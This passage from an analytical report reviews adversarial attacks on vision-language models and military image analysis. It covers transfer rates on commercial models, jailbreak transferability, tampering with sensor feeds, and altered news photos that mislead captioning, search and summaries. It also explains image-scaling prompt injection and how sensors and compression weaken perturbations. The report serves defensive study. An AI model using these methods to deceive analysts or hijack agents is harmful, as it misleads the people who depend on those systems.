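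The Zurich team describes its rates as lower bounds because an attacker can try many variants on the public version of a model and use only the ones that work. This holds for social media, where anyone can question Grok. Someone attacking a classified system can also test variants on the commercial version of the model it uses, but cannot check whether the military's version, with its own prompts and image processing, gives the same answer.

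### Results on GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their method on newer models and with far more pictures. They paired 1,000 ordinary photographs with 1,000 randomly chosen target photographs and altered each ordinary one to resemble its target, with a budget of 16/255. Each commercial model had to describe the altered picture and the target picture in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a success. On average, the attack succeeded in 66.7 percent of cases. For each model, the table compares it with the better of two strong earlier attacks that used the same surrogates and budget.

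| Model | Jia and colleagues' attack | Better earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 71.3% |

These rates are high for targeted attacks on random pairs. They are not directly comparable with the Zurich results, partly because the budget is twice as large. The scoring was also fairly generous, because the judge was instructed to ignore fine details and to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or leave things out. A picture that the model described as a truck on a road would probably pass even if the target showed a different kind of truck. That is good enough for an opponent who wants to replace a missile launcher with a civilian truck, but not for one who needs a particular type of vehicle. The researchers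 also used only one request, for a short description, while an analyst may ask much more specific questions.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. On an older group of six commercial models, the new method averaged a 75.0 percent success rate on the same 1,000 pairs. Chain of Attack, an earlier method from 2025, averaged 0.1 percent with the same surrogates and budget. Tested only with Chain of Attack, those models would have looked practically immune. Results from small experiments also need some caution, because the new method scored 85.5 percent on the same six models when the team used only 100 pairs.

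The newer GPT and Claude models were a little harder to fool than their predecessors. The attack success rate fell from 69.6 percent on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7 and 61.4 percent on the three GPT-5.6 models, and from 82.2 percent on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6 percent on Claude Opus 5. It rose from 77.6 percent on Google's Flash 3.5 to 81.2 percent on Flash 3.7.

Comparing the answers of two models from different companies appears to be a weak check for such errors. The attack fails on Claude Opus 5 for 244 of the 1,000 pictures and on Gemini 3.7 Flash for 188, so at least 568 pictures fool both models, provided that the researchers sent both the same altered files, as their method allows. The Zurich team found much the same in its smaller test, where seven of the eight photographs fooled every model at least once in five tries. Altered portraits also misled the reverse image search engines that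 the team tried, which are meant to find the source of a picture.

### Why image jailbreaks rarely transfer

By contrast, earlier research on jailbreaks had found little transfer between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open VLMs. They optimized each image to make a model comply with a range of harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and how useful the answers were. Each image worked on the model it was optimized for, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Images optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

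These results differ from the 2026 results mostly because the attackers optimized different things. An attack on the encoder doesn't depend on a particular language model, because developers build every VLM to describe its encoder's output. If two VLMs share an unchanged encoder, the altered image produces the same wrong vectors in both.

A jailbreak has to get past the language model's refusals, and gradient optimization finds whatever vectors have that effect in one particular model. Those vectors reach the language model through a small connecting network, which differs from one VLM to the next. Schaeffer and colleagues compared two VLMs that started from identical parts, but in one of them the connecting network was first trained alone, before being trained together with the language model. A jailbreak made on the other VLM did not transfer to this one at all. They took this as strong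 evidence that the connection between the encoder and the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

Their second explanation is that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 512 by 512 pixel image can take roughly 10 to the power of 2 million different forms, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 for the short strings used in text jailbreaks, so there may be a huge number of images that jailbreak one model but very few that jailbreak two. This can't be the full explanation, because a perturbation with a budget of 8/255 also has an enormous number of possible forms, and misreadings still transfer between models.

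Attacks other than jailbreaks can also fail to transfer between models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Image Hijacks* optimized images against two VLMs for purposes other than jailbreaking and could not demonstrate transfer either. It seems that an opponent without a model's weights can often make it misread a picture, but has much less chance of dictating its exact words or making it leak its conversation.

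The evidence on jailbreaks is older, and its conclusions may not hold. Zhang and colleagues in Zurich cite papers from 2024 and 2025 that also found unreliable transfer for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in images, but they did not test jailbreaks. Schaeffer's team reported that their own serious attempts at transferable jailbreaks had mostly failed, but stressed that they were not ruling such attacks out. They said they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated ones. Misreading attacks have improved a great deal since Chain of Attack, and a better method could make jailbreaks transfer more reliably too.

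### Untested cases in defense work

Almost all of these experiments used everyday photographs, portraits, products or tiny pictures of single objects. None of the three studies of VLMs tested transfer on satellite or drone images. Transfer could be weaker there, because public encoders learned mainly from ground-level pictures and may differ more in how they represent a vehicle seen from above. It could also be stronger, because developers of overhead detectors draw on a few public collections of labeled images. That would bring them closer to RAND's experiment, where both sides trained on such similar data that Red's ignorance hardly mattered. The same uncertainty applies to infrared models, which are trained on different data.

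The published tests also leave out models adapted for government use. Palantir named the makers of GPT, Grok and Gemini among Maven's new suppliers, and the 2026 studies attacked commercial models from all three. A perturbation that fools the commercial version will probably fool a government version with the same encoder, since extra instructions and looser refusals don't change the vectors the encoder produces. If the developer has also trained the encoder on classified imagery, the two versions could differ much more on the images that matter. Neither the Zurich team nor Jia and colleagues measured how quickly a misreading attack loses its effect as developers train a model further.

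If an opponent steals the weights of the model in use, the white-box results apply and the attack doesn't need to transfer. But a military that updates its models often may have replaced that model by the time the opponent is ready, and the attack would then have to transfer to the new one.

The closest evidence again comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who attacked a VLM after one full pass through its training data and tried the image on later versions of the same model. The harmfulness score was about 87.5 percent on the version they attacked. On the version trained for two more passes, it was about 40 percent, not far above the 30 percent without an attack. When they instead added new training data to an otherwise identical model, the score stayed between 40 and 60 percent.

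An attacker could make up for some of this by collecting several versions. Images optimized against eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as images optimized against the target itself, except against the one target whose connecting network was trained separately. So stealing a series of checkpoints would help an attacker more than stealing only the latest.

These figures are all for jailbreaks, which depend on the parts of the model that the extra training changed. An attack on the encoder should survive such an update far better if the developer keeps the encoder frozen, as in the standard LLaVA recipe, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not test an encoder attack.

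## Altered images and recordings that arrive as files

An attacker who delivers an image file doesn't have to guess the camera's distance, angle or light, unlike someone who paints a pattern on a vehicle. The other side's software receives the pixel values the attacker computed, apart from any changes caused by compression and resizing, and the attacker can compute a new alteration for each picture.

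The adversary must still get the file to the model. They can break into a sensor data feed, or publish or leave behind something that the other side will collect on its own.

### Breaking into a sensor feed

Zhang and colleagues at RAND left digital delivery out of their assessment because once Red was inside Blue's network, it could do something more destructive than fool a classifier. They acknowledge that an intruder could instead manipulate the data subtly and stay in the network.

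That second option may be worth more to Red than the first. If Blue's drone video goes dark, Blue knows it has lost a source and starts looking for the intruder. If the video keeps arriving and the software finds nothing in it, Blue may conclude that there is nothing to find. According to the RAND report, Blue is at a disadvantage in detecting attacks that hide objects, and how soon it notices one depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

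A better objection is that an intruder has other ways to hide the launcher without being noticed. Red could replay yesterday's footage, paint the launcher out of each frame, or delete its entry from the detector's output, and none of these requires the weights of Blue's model. A perturbation is the better tool only in the fairly narrow case where Red can alter the video but cannot reach the software that handles the detections, and people on Blue's side are also watching the video, so it has to look right.

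In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organization TNO tested an attack that would suit those conditions. They computed a single faint pattern, with a budget of 8/255, and laid it over every frame of recorded video of military and civilian vehicles. One version, computed only from footage of vehicles 1,500 meters away, cut the vehicle detector's accuracy score by a median of more than 95 percent at the other distances. Another, computed from two types of vehicle, did the same for the seven remaining types.

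The attacker needs the detector's weights to make the pattern, but only needs access to the camera or its output stream to use it. The TNO team had the weights of the detector it attacked, and calls this a worst case. It considers a successful attack on a real system unlikely, because militaries protect their systems with encryption, access controls and physical security, but expects that such an attack would have severe consequences.

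An intrusion could also weaken one of RAND's main defenses, combining several kinds of sensor. Zhang and colleagues expect Red to find it much harder to trick three kinds of sensor at once "without a digital injection method." If all three feeds pass through the same network, a single intruder could alter them all.

Strong cyber defense is the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI adds no new kinds of vulnerability to existing cyber risks, although interference with data could do more damage once commanders depend on AI. However, cyber defense doesn't help much when the defender's own staff bring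 in the altered file.

### Material that analysts collect themselves

Analysts collect social media posts, broadcasts, commercial imagery and the contents of seized phones. Sam Bresnick and Probasco wrote in November 2026 that AI systems that support military decisions generally work better with more data, so their operators have a reason to mix military and intelligence data with commercial and open-source information. The US system involved in the near-boarding of a Chinese ship, for example, had access to both signals intelligence and open-source data. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Pentagon announced in May 2026 that it had reached deals with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. If analysts import public pictures into those networks, an opponent can get a file to a model there without breaking into anything.

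Pictures can also gain credibility as they pass through intermediaries. Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The pictures came from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through the French agency Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted that he had fed images from a Revolutionary Guards platform into this supply chain without labeling them. Someone who finds such a picture in a database may see only the name of a respectable agency.

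The division of labor in open-source work adds to this problem. In a panel discussion covered in ClearanceJobs' *The Future of OSINT* (2025), one participant argued that analysts can focus on insight only if someone else focuses on sourcing. That is sensible, but the person who interprets a picture may then not know how it was obtained. Another participant said users need to know the provenance, credibility and timeliness of the information.

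### One photograph, from posting to report

A state news agency might want to impress its own public with a photograph of a missile launcher on a country road, but not want foreign databases to file the picture under missile launchers. Before posting it, the agency's technicians could alter it so that readers still see a launcher but public image encoders place it close to a photograph of a farm truck.

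That day, a foreign intelligence service's software copies the picture along with thousands of others and saves the text published next to it. If the text mentions a launcher, a simple word search will still find the picture, so the agency has to word its article carefully.

Next, a VLM writes a one-line caption. The attack may fail here, but if it works, the caption says that a farm truck is driving along a road. The short caption helps the attacker. Zhang and colleagues in Zurich altered a photograph of Tylenol, a common painkiller, so that encoders matched it to Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. They then asked Grok 4.2 whether the product was safe during pregnancy. Grok wrongly said no and gave a long explanation that mentioned Roaccutane, which could have alerted an attentive reader. When the researchers asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong answer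 without the explanation.

Later, an analyst searches the database for missile launchers in the region. The search tool compares the query with the captions, or directly with the encoder's vectors. The altered picture's caption and vector are both wrong, so it doesn't appear in the results. A search by place or date would return the picture, and the analyst would recognize the launcher immediately.

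Finally, a language model summarizes all the captions from the region. It never receives the images, so it cannot correct the mistake. The report might then state that a review of 300 images found only civilian vehicles, which sounds like solid evidence although nobody has looked at the images.

The agency could also alter a picture of a farm truck so that the software identifies it as a launcher. The software would probably then pass the picture to an analyst, who would see a truck and lose a few minutes. Either way, the agency can alter only the pictures it publishes. If a resident photographs the same launcher and posts the picture elsewhere, the software receives an unaltered image.

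The same applies to recordings, such as radio broadcasts and voice messages posted online, where the publisher controls every audio sample. A publisher could add the kind of faint noise that Ziv and colleagues added to speech files. An analyst who doesn't speak the language can't check a transcript by listening to the recording, so a wrong transcript may be harder to catch than a wrong caption.

### When a second tool repeats the error

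Analysts can recognize a launcher by sight, but not every face, so they might use a reverse image search to check a model's identification of an unfamiliar man in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues in Zurich tried this with altered portraits. Google's search correctly identified an unaltered photograph of Donald Trump, but it returned results about Elon Musk after the researchers altered the photograph to match Musk. When they altered a photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy to match an AI-generated face, Google, Yandex and Bing all returned only generic results. A screenshot of an altered picture was enough to mislead the search.

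An analyst in this position would have two tools that give the same wrong name, and might take the second as confirmation. The researchers had computed the changes against public CLIP encoders, not against any search engine. The changes probably also worked on the search engines because those engines compare pictures using vectors from encoders similar to CLIP. The researchers conclude that giving a model access to web search is unlikely to prevent such misidentifications.

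These few examples don't give a failure rate for reverse image search. Another of the team's experiments offers better evidence that separate tools fail together. The researchers altered ten explicit photographs to match pictures of dolls and teddy bears. Two commercial nudity detectors had flagged the originals with average confidence above 98 percent, but both rated all 100 altered versions neutral, with average confidence of about 91 percent.

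Checking an image against a different kind of information works better than using another tool that reads the same pixels. The Zurich team altered an entire screenshot of a New York Times article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki so that it matched a picture of Musk. Asked who the person in the article was, five of six models named Musk in every attempt, although the text named Ahn. The attack failed when the researchers asked what the article said about the person. The model then read the headline, found the full article through a web search and gave the right name. A search that starts from the altered picture instead of the text can repeat the error. This matters for seized phones, which often hold many screenshots and photographed documents.

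### Provenance records and independent copies

A provenance record describes where a picture came from and what has happened to it since. The strongest kind uses a digital signature, in which the camera computes a short code from the pixels and signs it with a secret key. If anyone later changes a pixel, the code no longer matches. Zhang and colleagues in Zurich mention such checks, which tie an image to the device that captured it, as a hypothetical solution.

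Signatures suit a military's own sensor feeds, because the military controls both the camera and the software that checks the signature. If an intruder altered the video in transit, the signature would no longer match, unless the intruder had also stolen the key or broken into the camera. Signatures help less with collected material, because most people publish pictures without them, and an opponent's unsigned picture therefore gives little reason for suspicion. A signed picture can also be harmful. The news agency in the example could sign its altered photograph with its own key, and the signature would correctly show that the agency had published it.

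Watermarks cover even less. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that AFP found SynthID, Google's invisible mark for images made with its AI, in a fake satellite picture from the Iran war. A real photograph altered with a perturbation computed using public encoders would carry no such mark.

Comparing suspect pictures with other imagery works well against fabricated scenes. The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times posted a picture that supposedly showed a destroyed US radar in Qatar. Researchers recognized it as an altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, partly because a row of parked cars was in the same position in both. The satellite company Vantor used its own images to help refute photographs of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger. However, a fake picture doesn't prove that the claim it was meant to support is false. According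 to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*, imagery from the satellite company Planet Labs did show damage to the US radar system.

A perturbed photograph is a harder case because what it shows is true. An analyst who compared the news agency's picture with a satellite image of the same road would see a launcher in both. The error is in the model's caption, so someone has to compare the model's output for the two pictures. If the model finds a launcher in the satellite image and a farm truck in the photograph, an analyst has a reason to check the pictures.

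An analyst with an exact copy of the original could find the change by subtracting one picture from the other, which would leave a faint pattern across the whole frame. But the opponent may never have published the original, and a reverse image search may miss it even if they did. Recompressed copies also differ slightly from one another, which could mask a small perturbation.

Independent imagery has also become scarcer. During the Iran war, Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases, according to The Decoder. This will affect governments with their own satellites less than journalists and independent researchers.

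### Whether it has happened

The Straits Times, The Decoder and Hindustan Times describe fake pictures, generated with AI or edited to deceive people. None of the outlets reports an image computed with gradients to mislead a model. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues in Zurich still discussed what platforms should do if attacks like theirs "start appearing in the wild," which suggests they didn't know of any cases either.

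The lack of published cases is weak evidence that no one has tried such an attack. Many people saw the Tehran Times picture, and some noticed the parked cars. A perturbed photograph would look normal to the same people, and the only sign of the attack would be a wrong caption in a database. An intelligence service that found such a photograph would have little reason to publish it.

However, an ordinary fake is cheap to make, needs no surrogate model and can fool both people and software. An opponent would mainly want a perturbation when the same picture has to look different to people and to software, as with the news agency's launcher.

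## What sensors and image processing do to a perturbation

The pixel values in an altered image file usually change again before a model reads them. A pattern on a vehicle goes through many more steps. Light from it passes through the air and a lens to a sensor, which turns the light into numbers. Software then reduces each number to 8 bits, fits the picture to a map, cuts it into tiles and compresses it. Finally, the model's own software resizes the result.

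A perturbation only has to survive the stages after the attacker introduces it. Paint on a roof has to survive the effects of the air, the lens, the sensor and image processing. A pattern that an intruder adds to a drone's video feed bypasses the air, lens and sensor, and a photograph posted online may undergo only compression and resizing.

### Air and lens

Haze dims the light from the ground and adds nearly uniform gray light, which reduces the contrast between dark and bright areas. If 60 percent of the light from the ground gets through, a difference of 200 brightness steps within a pattern shrinks to 120. The vehicle loses contrast in the same proportion, so haze weakens both the attack and the visual evidence of the vehicle.

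Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, inserted optimized patches into overhead photographs of cars and measured how much a detector's confidence in each car fell. Their five patches reduced confidence by an average of 60 to 88 percent in the original photographs. Most of the effect remained when they added simulated snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves, with average reductions of 56 to 77 percent. Patches of random colors also reduced confidence by 22 to 51 percent in the original photographs, so part of the reduction comes from covering a car with anything at all.

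This is weak evidence about satellites because the photographs were taken from heights of 40 and 60 meters and the weather was simulated with software built for road scenes. Simulating weather while computing the patch did not make it more effective. In one of the two locations, the patch trained on weather cut scores by 69 percent in the weather test, compared with 77 percent for the patch trained without it. The other location showed the same pattern.

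Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also found that weather training does not necessarily help. However, their patches have the same dimensions as those of Du and colleagues, and their range of field results for roof patches matches the range from one of the earlier study's locations to three decimal places, so it would be unwise to count the two studies as independent.

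The optics also blur the picture. In visible light, a telescope with a mirror 1.1 meters wide, orbiting at 500 kilometers, cannot separate points on the ground that are less than about 0.3 meters apart. Movement during the exposure adds blur. A truck driving at 20 meters per second travels 2 centimeters during a 1-millisecond exposure and 20 centimeters during a 10-millisecond exposure.

Data on how often perturbations survive either kind of blur are hard to find. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, rendered thousands of drone views of vehicles in a simulated city, but their virtual camera stands still and the weather is always clear. Their attack success rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be against a moving drone.

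### Pixel size and the sampling limit

A pixel records the average light from one small square of ground. To show stripes, a camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes. If the stripes are narrower, each pixel mixes light and dark, and the pattern turns gray. If the mix changes slowly from one pixel to the next, the pattern instead appears as broad false bands, like those on a striped shirt on television. Either way, the model does not receive the pattern the attacker designed.

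In a satellite image with a ground sample distance of 0.3 meters, each pixel covers 0.3 meters of ground, so a car 4 meters long and 2 meters wide fills about 13 by 7 pixels. The finest stripes that survive repeat every 0.6 meters, so six pairs fit along the car and three across it. An attacker who painted the entire car would control 91 pixels, or 273 numbers at three per pixel. In the earlier linear example, changing 273 numbers by half the brightness range moves the score by 273 × 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.14, compared with 10.6 for a faint change to the whole image. Real detectors give more weight to the pixels on a car than to the rest of the scene, so the paint would have more effect than this calculation suggests, but the attacker still has very few pixels to change.

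Du and colleagues say their results show a palpable threat to software that processes satellite images. Their roof patches measured about 1.2 by 0.8 meters and would cover about 4 by 3 pixels at 0.3 meters per pixel, so the conclusion goes well beyond what they photographed.

Shrestha and colleagues build the limit into the optimization. They calculate how many dots of the printed pattern fall within one camera pixel:

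ρ = *Rg* / *s*

Here *R* is the number of dots across the pattern, *g* is the ground sample distance and *s* is the pattern's width in meters. Their main design is a 2-meter decal with 256 dots across, seen at 0.056 meters per pixel. Each camera pixel covers about 7 dots in each direction, or roughly 50 in all, so a sharper printer would not help the attacker. Their software blurs away the detail the camera cannot record before it tests the pattern on the model.

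They then tested the decal at different altitudes on a model that labels every pixel of an image, and they had access to its weights. The table covers views from almost directly overhead and counts a success when the model missed a vehicle it had found without the decal. The pixel counts are calculated from the simulated camera's focal length.

| Camera altitude | Pixels across the decal | Attack success rate |
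|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 | 3.6% |

Each row is based on only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, but the drop is too large to be a sampling accident. The attack had almost stopped working when the decal was still more than 20 pixels wide. In a satellite image at 0.3 meters per pixel, the decal would be about 7 pixels wide. An attack can therefore fail long before it reaches the two-pixel limit. In RAND's flights over a Jeep, printed patches stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 meters).

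The viewing angle also matters, because a slanted view squeezes the pattern in one direction. Across all altitudes, the decal succeeded in 28.9 percent of views within 10 degrees of vertical and in none beyond 60 degrees. These results are for one model. On four object detectors, the decal did hardly better than a plain decal of the same size.

### From raw readings to a stored file

Some measurements exist for the software that processes an image after the sensor. Jia and colleagues altered image files with a budget of 16/255, processed them in several ways and sent them to six commercial VLMs. They intended the processing as a defense, but ordinary software also applies JPEG compression to millions of pictures a day. The table gives average success rates for 100 pairs of pictures, for their attack and for the best earlier one.

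| Processing | Jia and colleagues' attack | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 69.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3% | 64.0% |
| Reduction to 4 bits per color | 77.8% | 60.5% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% | 38.2% |

**Noise.** Every sensor adds small random errors, especially in poor light. These should do little to a perturbation, because random changes mostly cancel out, as they did in the linear example. Software that cleans up the noise is a bigger obstacle. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3-by-3 block centered on it, which removes isolated specks and many fine changes. It reduced attack success more than anything else in the table, though the newer attack still worked more than half the time.

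**Conversion to 8 bits.** Many satellite sensors record at least 11 bits (2,048 brightness levels), while most models take 8 bits (256 levels). Software selects which part of the sensor's range to spread over the 256 levels, and the attacker does not control that choice. A narrow range exaggerates a faint pattern on the ground, while a wide one can make it disappear.

Rounding itself weakens a perturbation less than one might expect. With 4 bits per color, only 16 levels remain, 17 steps apart, which is more than the perturbation budget of 16 steps. But a shift of 8 steps still pushes about 8 pixels in 17 over a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by 17 steps. The average shift is still 8 steps, so the small shifts still add up across the image. Rounding to 256 levels alters the perturbation much less than rounding to 16.

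In **geometric correction**, mapping software warps a picture so that each pixel matches a location on the ground. The new pixels rarely line up with the old ones, so the software blends neighbors. If the new grid lies half a pixel to one side, each new pixel is the average of two old ones. An alternating pattern that repeats every two pixels then vanishes, while one that repeats every four keeps 71 percent of its contrast and one that repeats every eight keeps 92 percent. These percentages come from arithmetic, and measured success rates for this stage are as hard to find as those for lens blur.

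**Tiling.** Cutting a large scene into tiles doesn't change the pixel values, but each tile contains only part of a perturbation spread over the whole scene. The encoder's squares also start at new positions, which can break a perturbation that depends on one exact alignment. If the tiles overlap, a vehicle in the overlap appears at a different position in each tile, and the attack has to work in both. How much tiling hinders attackers in practice is another open question.

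**Compression.** JPEG divides a picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each as a mix of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the fine ones more heavily. At a moderate quality setting of 75, the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack fell by only about 5 percentage points, but their perturbation budget was fairly large. Compression more easily weakens a perturbation of 4/255, and heavier compression removes more of the perturbation.

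Video compression degrades some patterns more than others. It predicts most frames from their neighbors and stores only the differences. A pattern on a truck moves with the truck, so the software can predict it. A faint pattern fixed to the frame, such as one an intruder adds to a feed before compression, stays still while the scene moves behind it. It therefore takes more data to store and is likely to be removed when the data link is slow. Jia and colleagues tested only still pictures. Du and colleagues filmed their patches but did not separate the effect of compression from other effects.

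### Resizing inside the model

If a VLM's software shrinks a tile from 1,008 pixels wide to 336, the car from the example covers about 4 by 2 pixels and fits inside one of the encoder's 14-pixel squares. An attacker who painted the whole car would control 24 color values. Only stripes that repeat every 1.8 meters or more would survive, which allows two pairs of stripes along the car and one across it.

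At this size, the attacker has very few pixels to alter, and the model has very few from which to recognize an object. If a VLM misses an eight-pixel car, the cause is probably low resolution rather than an attack. Cutting the scene into smaller tiles instead of shrinking it preserves more pixels, which helps both the model and the attacker.

A perturbation loses less when the image reaches the model as a file than when a camera captures it. Companies that run commercial models do not disclose exactly how they resize images, and the success rates that Jia and colleagues measured on those models already include the effect of that resizing. A perturbation spread over a whole picture can evidently survive it.

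Shrinking can also help an attacker. Some resizing software uses only a few of the original pixels for each new one. If it shrinks a picture fourfold in each direction and keeps one pixel in 16, an attacker who changes only those pixels controls the small picture. The other 15 in 16 still show the original scene, so a person who opens the full picture sees something different from what the model receives. This image-scaling attack needs no gradients, but the attacker has to know or guess the resizing method. Software that averages all 16 pixels mostly prevents the attack, because the planted pixel makes up only 6 percent of each average.

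Recent work uses the same idea to hide written instructions that appear only when the image is shrunk. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports that an adaptive version of the attack had an 84.5 percent success rate over a range of scaling factors on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, while attacks that did not adapt averaged 32.1 percent.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They used an image generator to blend letters into busy textures such as foliage and woven cloth, so that the text becomes easier to read as the picture shrinks. They made 300 pictures and counted a success only if a model failed to find the text at 512 by 512 pixels but found it in the shrunken copy. Across four commercial models, the success rate was 58.75 percent at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68 percent at 128, 6.85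 percent at 224 and 5.60 percent at 336.

Few VLMs would shrink an ordinary photograph to 64 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test. At 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5, the effect nearly disappears. The effect on overview images of satellite scenes is less certain. The strongest result came from an eightfold reduction, and software that turns a scene 10,000 pixels wide into a 1,000-pixel overview shrinks it tenfold. Zhao and colleagues did not test scenes that large, so it is unclear whether the degree of shrinking or the tiny final size caused the strong result.

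A model that can read hidden text doesn't necessarily act on it. When Zhao's team placed the pictures in web pages that an AI agent was browsing, the agent's behavior changed in only about 4 percent of cases.

### Expectation over transformations

An attacker who knows that a pattern will go through all this can prepare for it. The standard method is expectation over transformations, where "expectation" is the mathematical term for an average. Athalye and colleagues developed it, and it produced the 3D-printed turtle that a program took for a rifle. Instead of one picture, the attacker optimizes over many simulated ones:

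minimize (1/*N*) Σ *S*(*t*ₖ(*x*, δ))

The pattern is δ, *x* is a scene, and each *t*ₖ is a random distortion that places the pattern in the scene as a camera might record it. *S* is the model's score for the object the attacker wants to hide, and *N* is the number of distortions. At each step, the attacker draws new distortions, computes the gradient of the average score through them and the model, and adjusts the pattern to lower that average. Du and colleagues varied the pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and added noise.

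Averaging over camera positions favors coarse patterns. Suppose the best pattern for one exact position has stripes one pixel wide. If the camera moves and the image shifts by one pixel, every light stripe lands where a dark one should be, and the attack pushes the score the wrong way. Over many positions, the pushes cancel. With stripes eight pixels wide, a one-pixel shift leaves seven of every eight pixels correct and reverses the other, so the pattern keeps three quarters of its effect. Optimization therefore removes the fine detail and keeps the large shapes.

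Perturbations made of large shapes also have to be stronger. In the linear example, the attacker matched the sign of every weight separately. If the pattern can only change in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the effect of each block depends on the sum of its 64 weights. With random signs, the weights mostly cancel, and the total shift falls to about a tenth, from 10.6 to roughly 1.1. To restore the original shift, the attacker would have to raise the budget from 8 to about 80 brightness steps, which anyone would notice. Real networks respond to shapes as well as to single pixels, so the increase needed is smaller, but large shapes still require a larger budget.

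Researchers often add a penalty for abrupt color changes between neighboring pixels, which makes the pattern even smoother. Woo and Lee found that a moderate penalty best balanced a strong attack with a printable, less unnatural look. When Shrestha and colleagues applied all their restrictions on detail, smoothness, color and design, the optimizer had 378 numbers to choose instead of 196,608, and the success rate of a 1.2-meter decal fell from 4.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

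The same researchers also measured how much less effective a patch is when it has to work across many vehicles and views. They took 24 overhead views of vehicles and computed a separate patch for each, with no simulated distortions and no limits on color or detail. All 24 patches succeeded, and on average they made the model lose 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single patch computed for all the vehicles and views in the training set, also without limits on color or detail, succeeded on 58 percent of the 24 views and made the model lose 6.5 percent of the pixels outside the patch.

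An attacker who alters image files directly can fit a perturbation to each one, but nobody can paint a separate pattern for each photograph a drone will take. This difference accounts for much of the advantage of digital attacks, even before counting any distortion from printing or the camera.

The method also depends on the attacker guessing the right distortions. It gives no protection against compression or a viewing angle that the attacker left out, and the weather experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that adding more distortions can weaken the pattern without making it more robust.

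### Video and RAND's 3.3 seconds

A camera that films a vehicle gives the model many chances to identify it despite an attack. Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculated that even if a patch on a moving vehicle fooled Blue's AI 99 percent of the time, the AI would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a clever algorithm to track it. They assumed a rate of 30 frames per second, at which 100 frames last 3.3 seconds, and errors that are uncorrelated from frame to frame.

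The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to software that processes every frame. On the same assumptions, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for ten seconds is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A VLM that samples one frame per second would detect the vehicle once every 100 seconds on average and miss it in 74 percent of 30-second clips.

The assumption about errors is weaker. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the vehicle from nearly the same distance and angle and in the same light, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If the patch still failed in 1 percent of frames, but always for a full second at a time, the vehicle would show up once every 100 seconds.

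The car park videos of Du and colleagues suggest that failures depend on lasting conditions. With patches on their roofs, three cars kept on average 21, 51 and 75 percent of their normal detection scores. The cause of the difference, perhaps the car's color or the shade it stood in, stayed the same from frame to frame. The simulated results for altitude and angle also suggest this, because a drone that circles at a fixed height keeps both nearly constant.

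Correlated errors can also hurt the attacker. Tracking software often ignores a detection that appears in a single frame, since ordinary false alarms look the same. If the software requires three detections in a row, and the patch works in 99 percent of frames with independent errors, it would pick up the vehicle about once every nine hours. If the patch instead failed for a full second at a time, the software would get 30 detections in a row and could start a track at once. RAND is right to warn that a nearly perfect patch is not enough, but its figure is a poor estimate of how long a vehicle could stay hidden.

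The assumed 99 percent was generous. At the lowest altitudes in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal hid the vehicle in 69 percent of views. If that rate held for each frame of a video and the errors were independent, software that requires three detections in a row would find the vehicle about every 1.6 seconds.

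## Printed patterns, camouflage and light seen by ordinary cameras

To hide a real vehicle, an attacker must print or paint a computed pattern onto a surface. The pattern then stays the same even when the camera's view changes. Researchers have printed such patterns and photographed them in a desert, on a street, in a car park and on model cars. Results range from large drops in detection scores to no measurable effect.

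### Colors a printer can make

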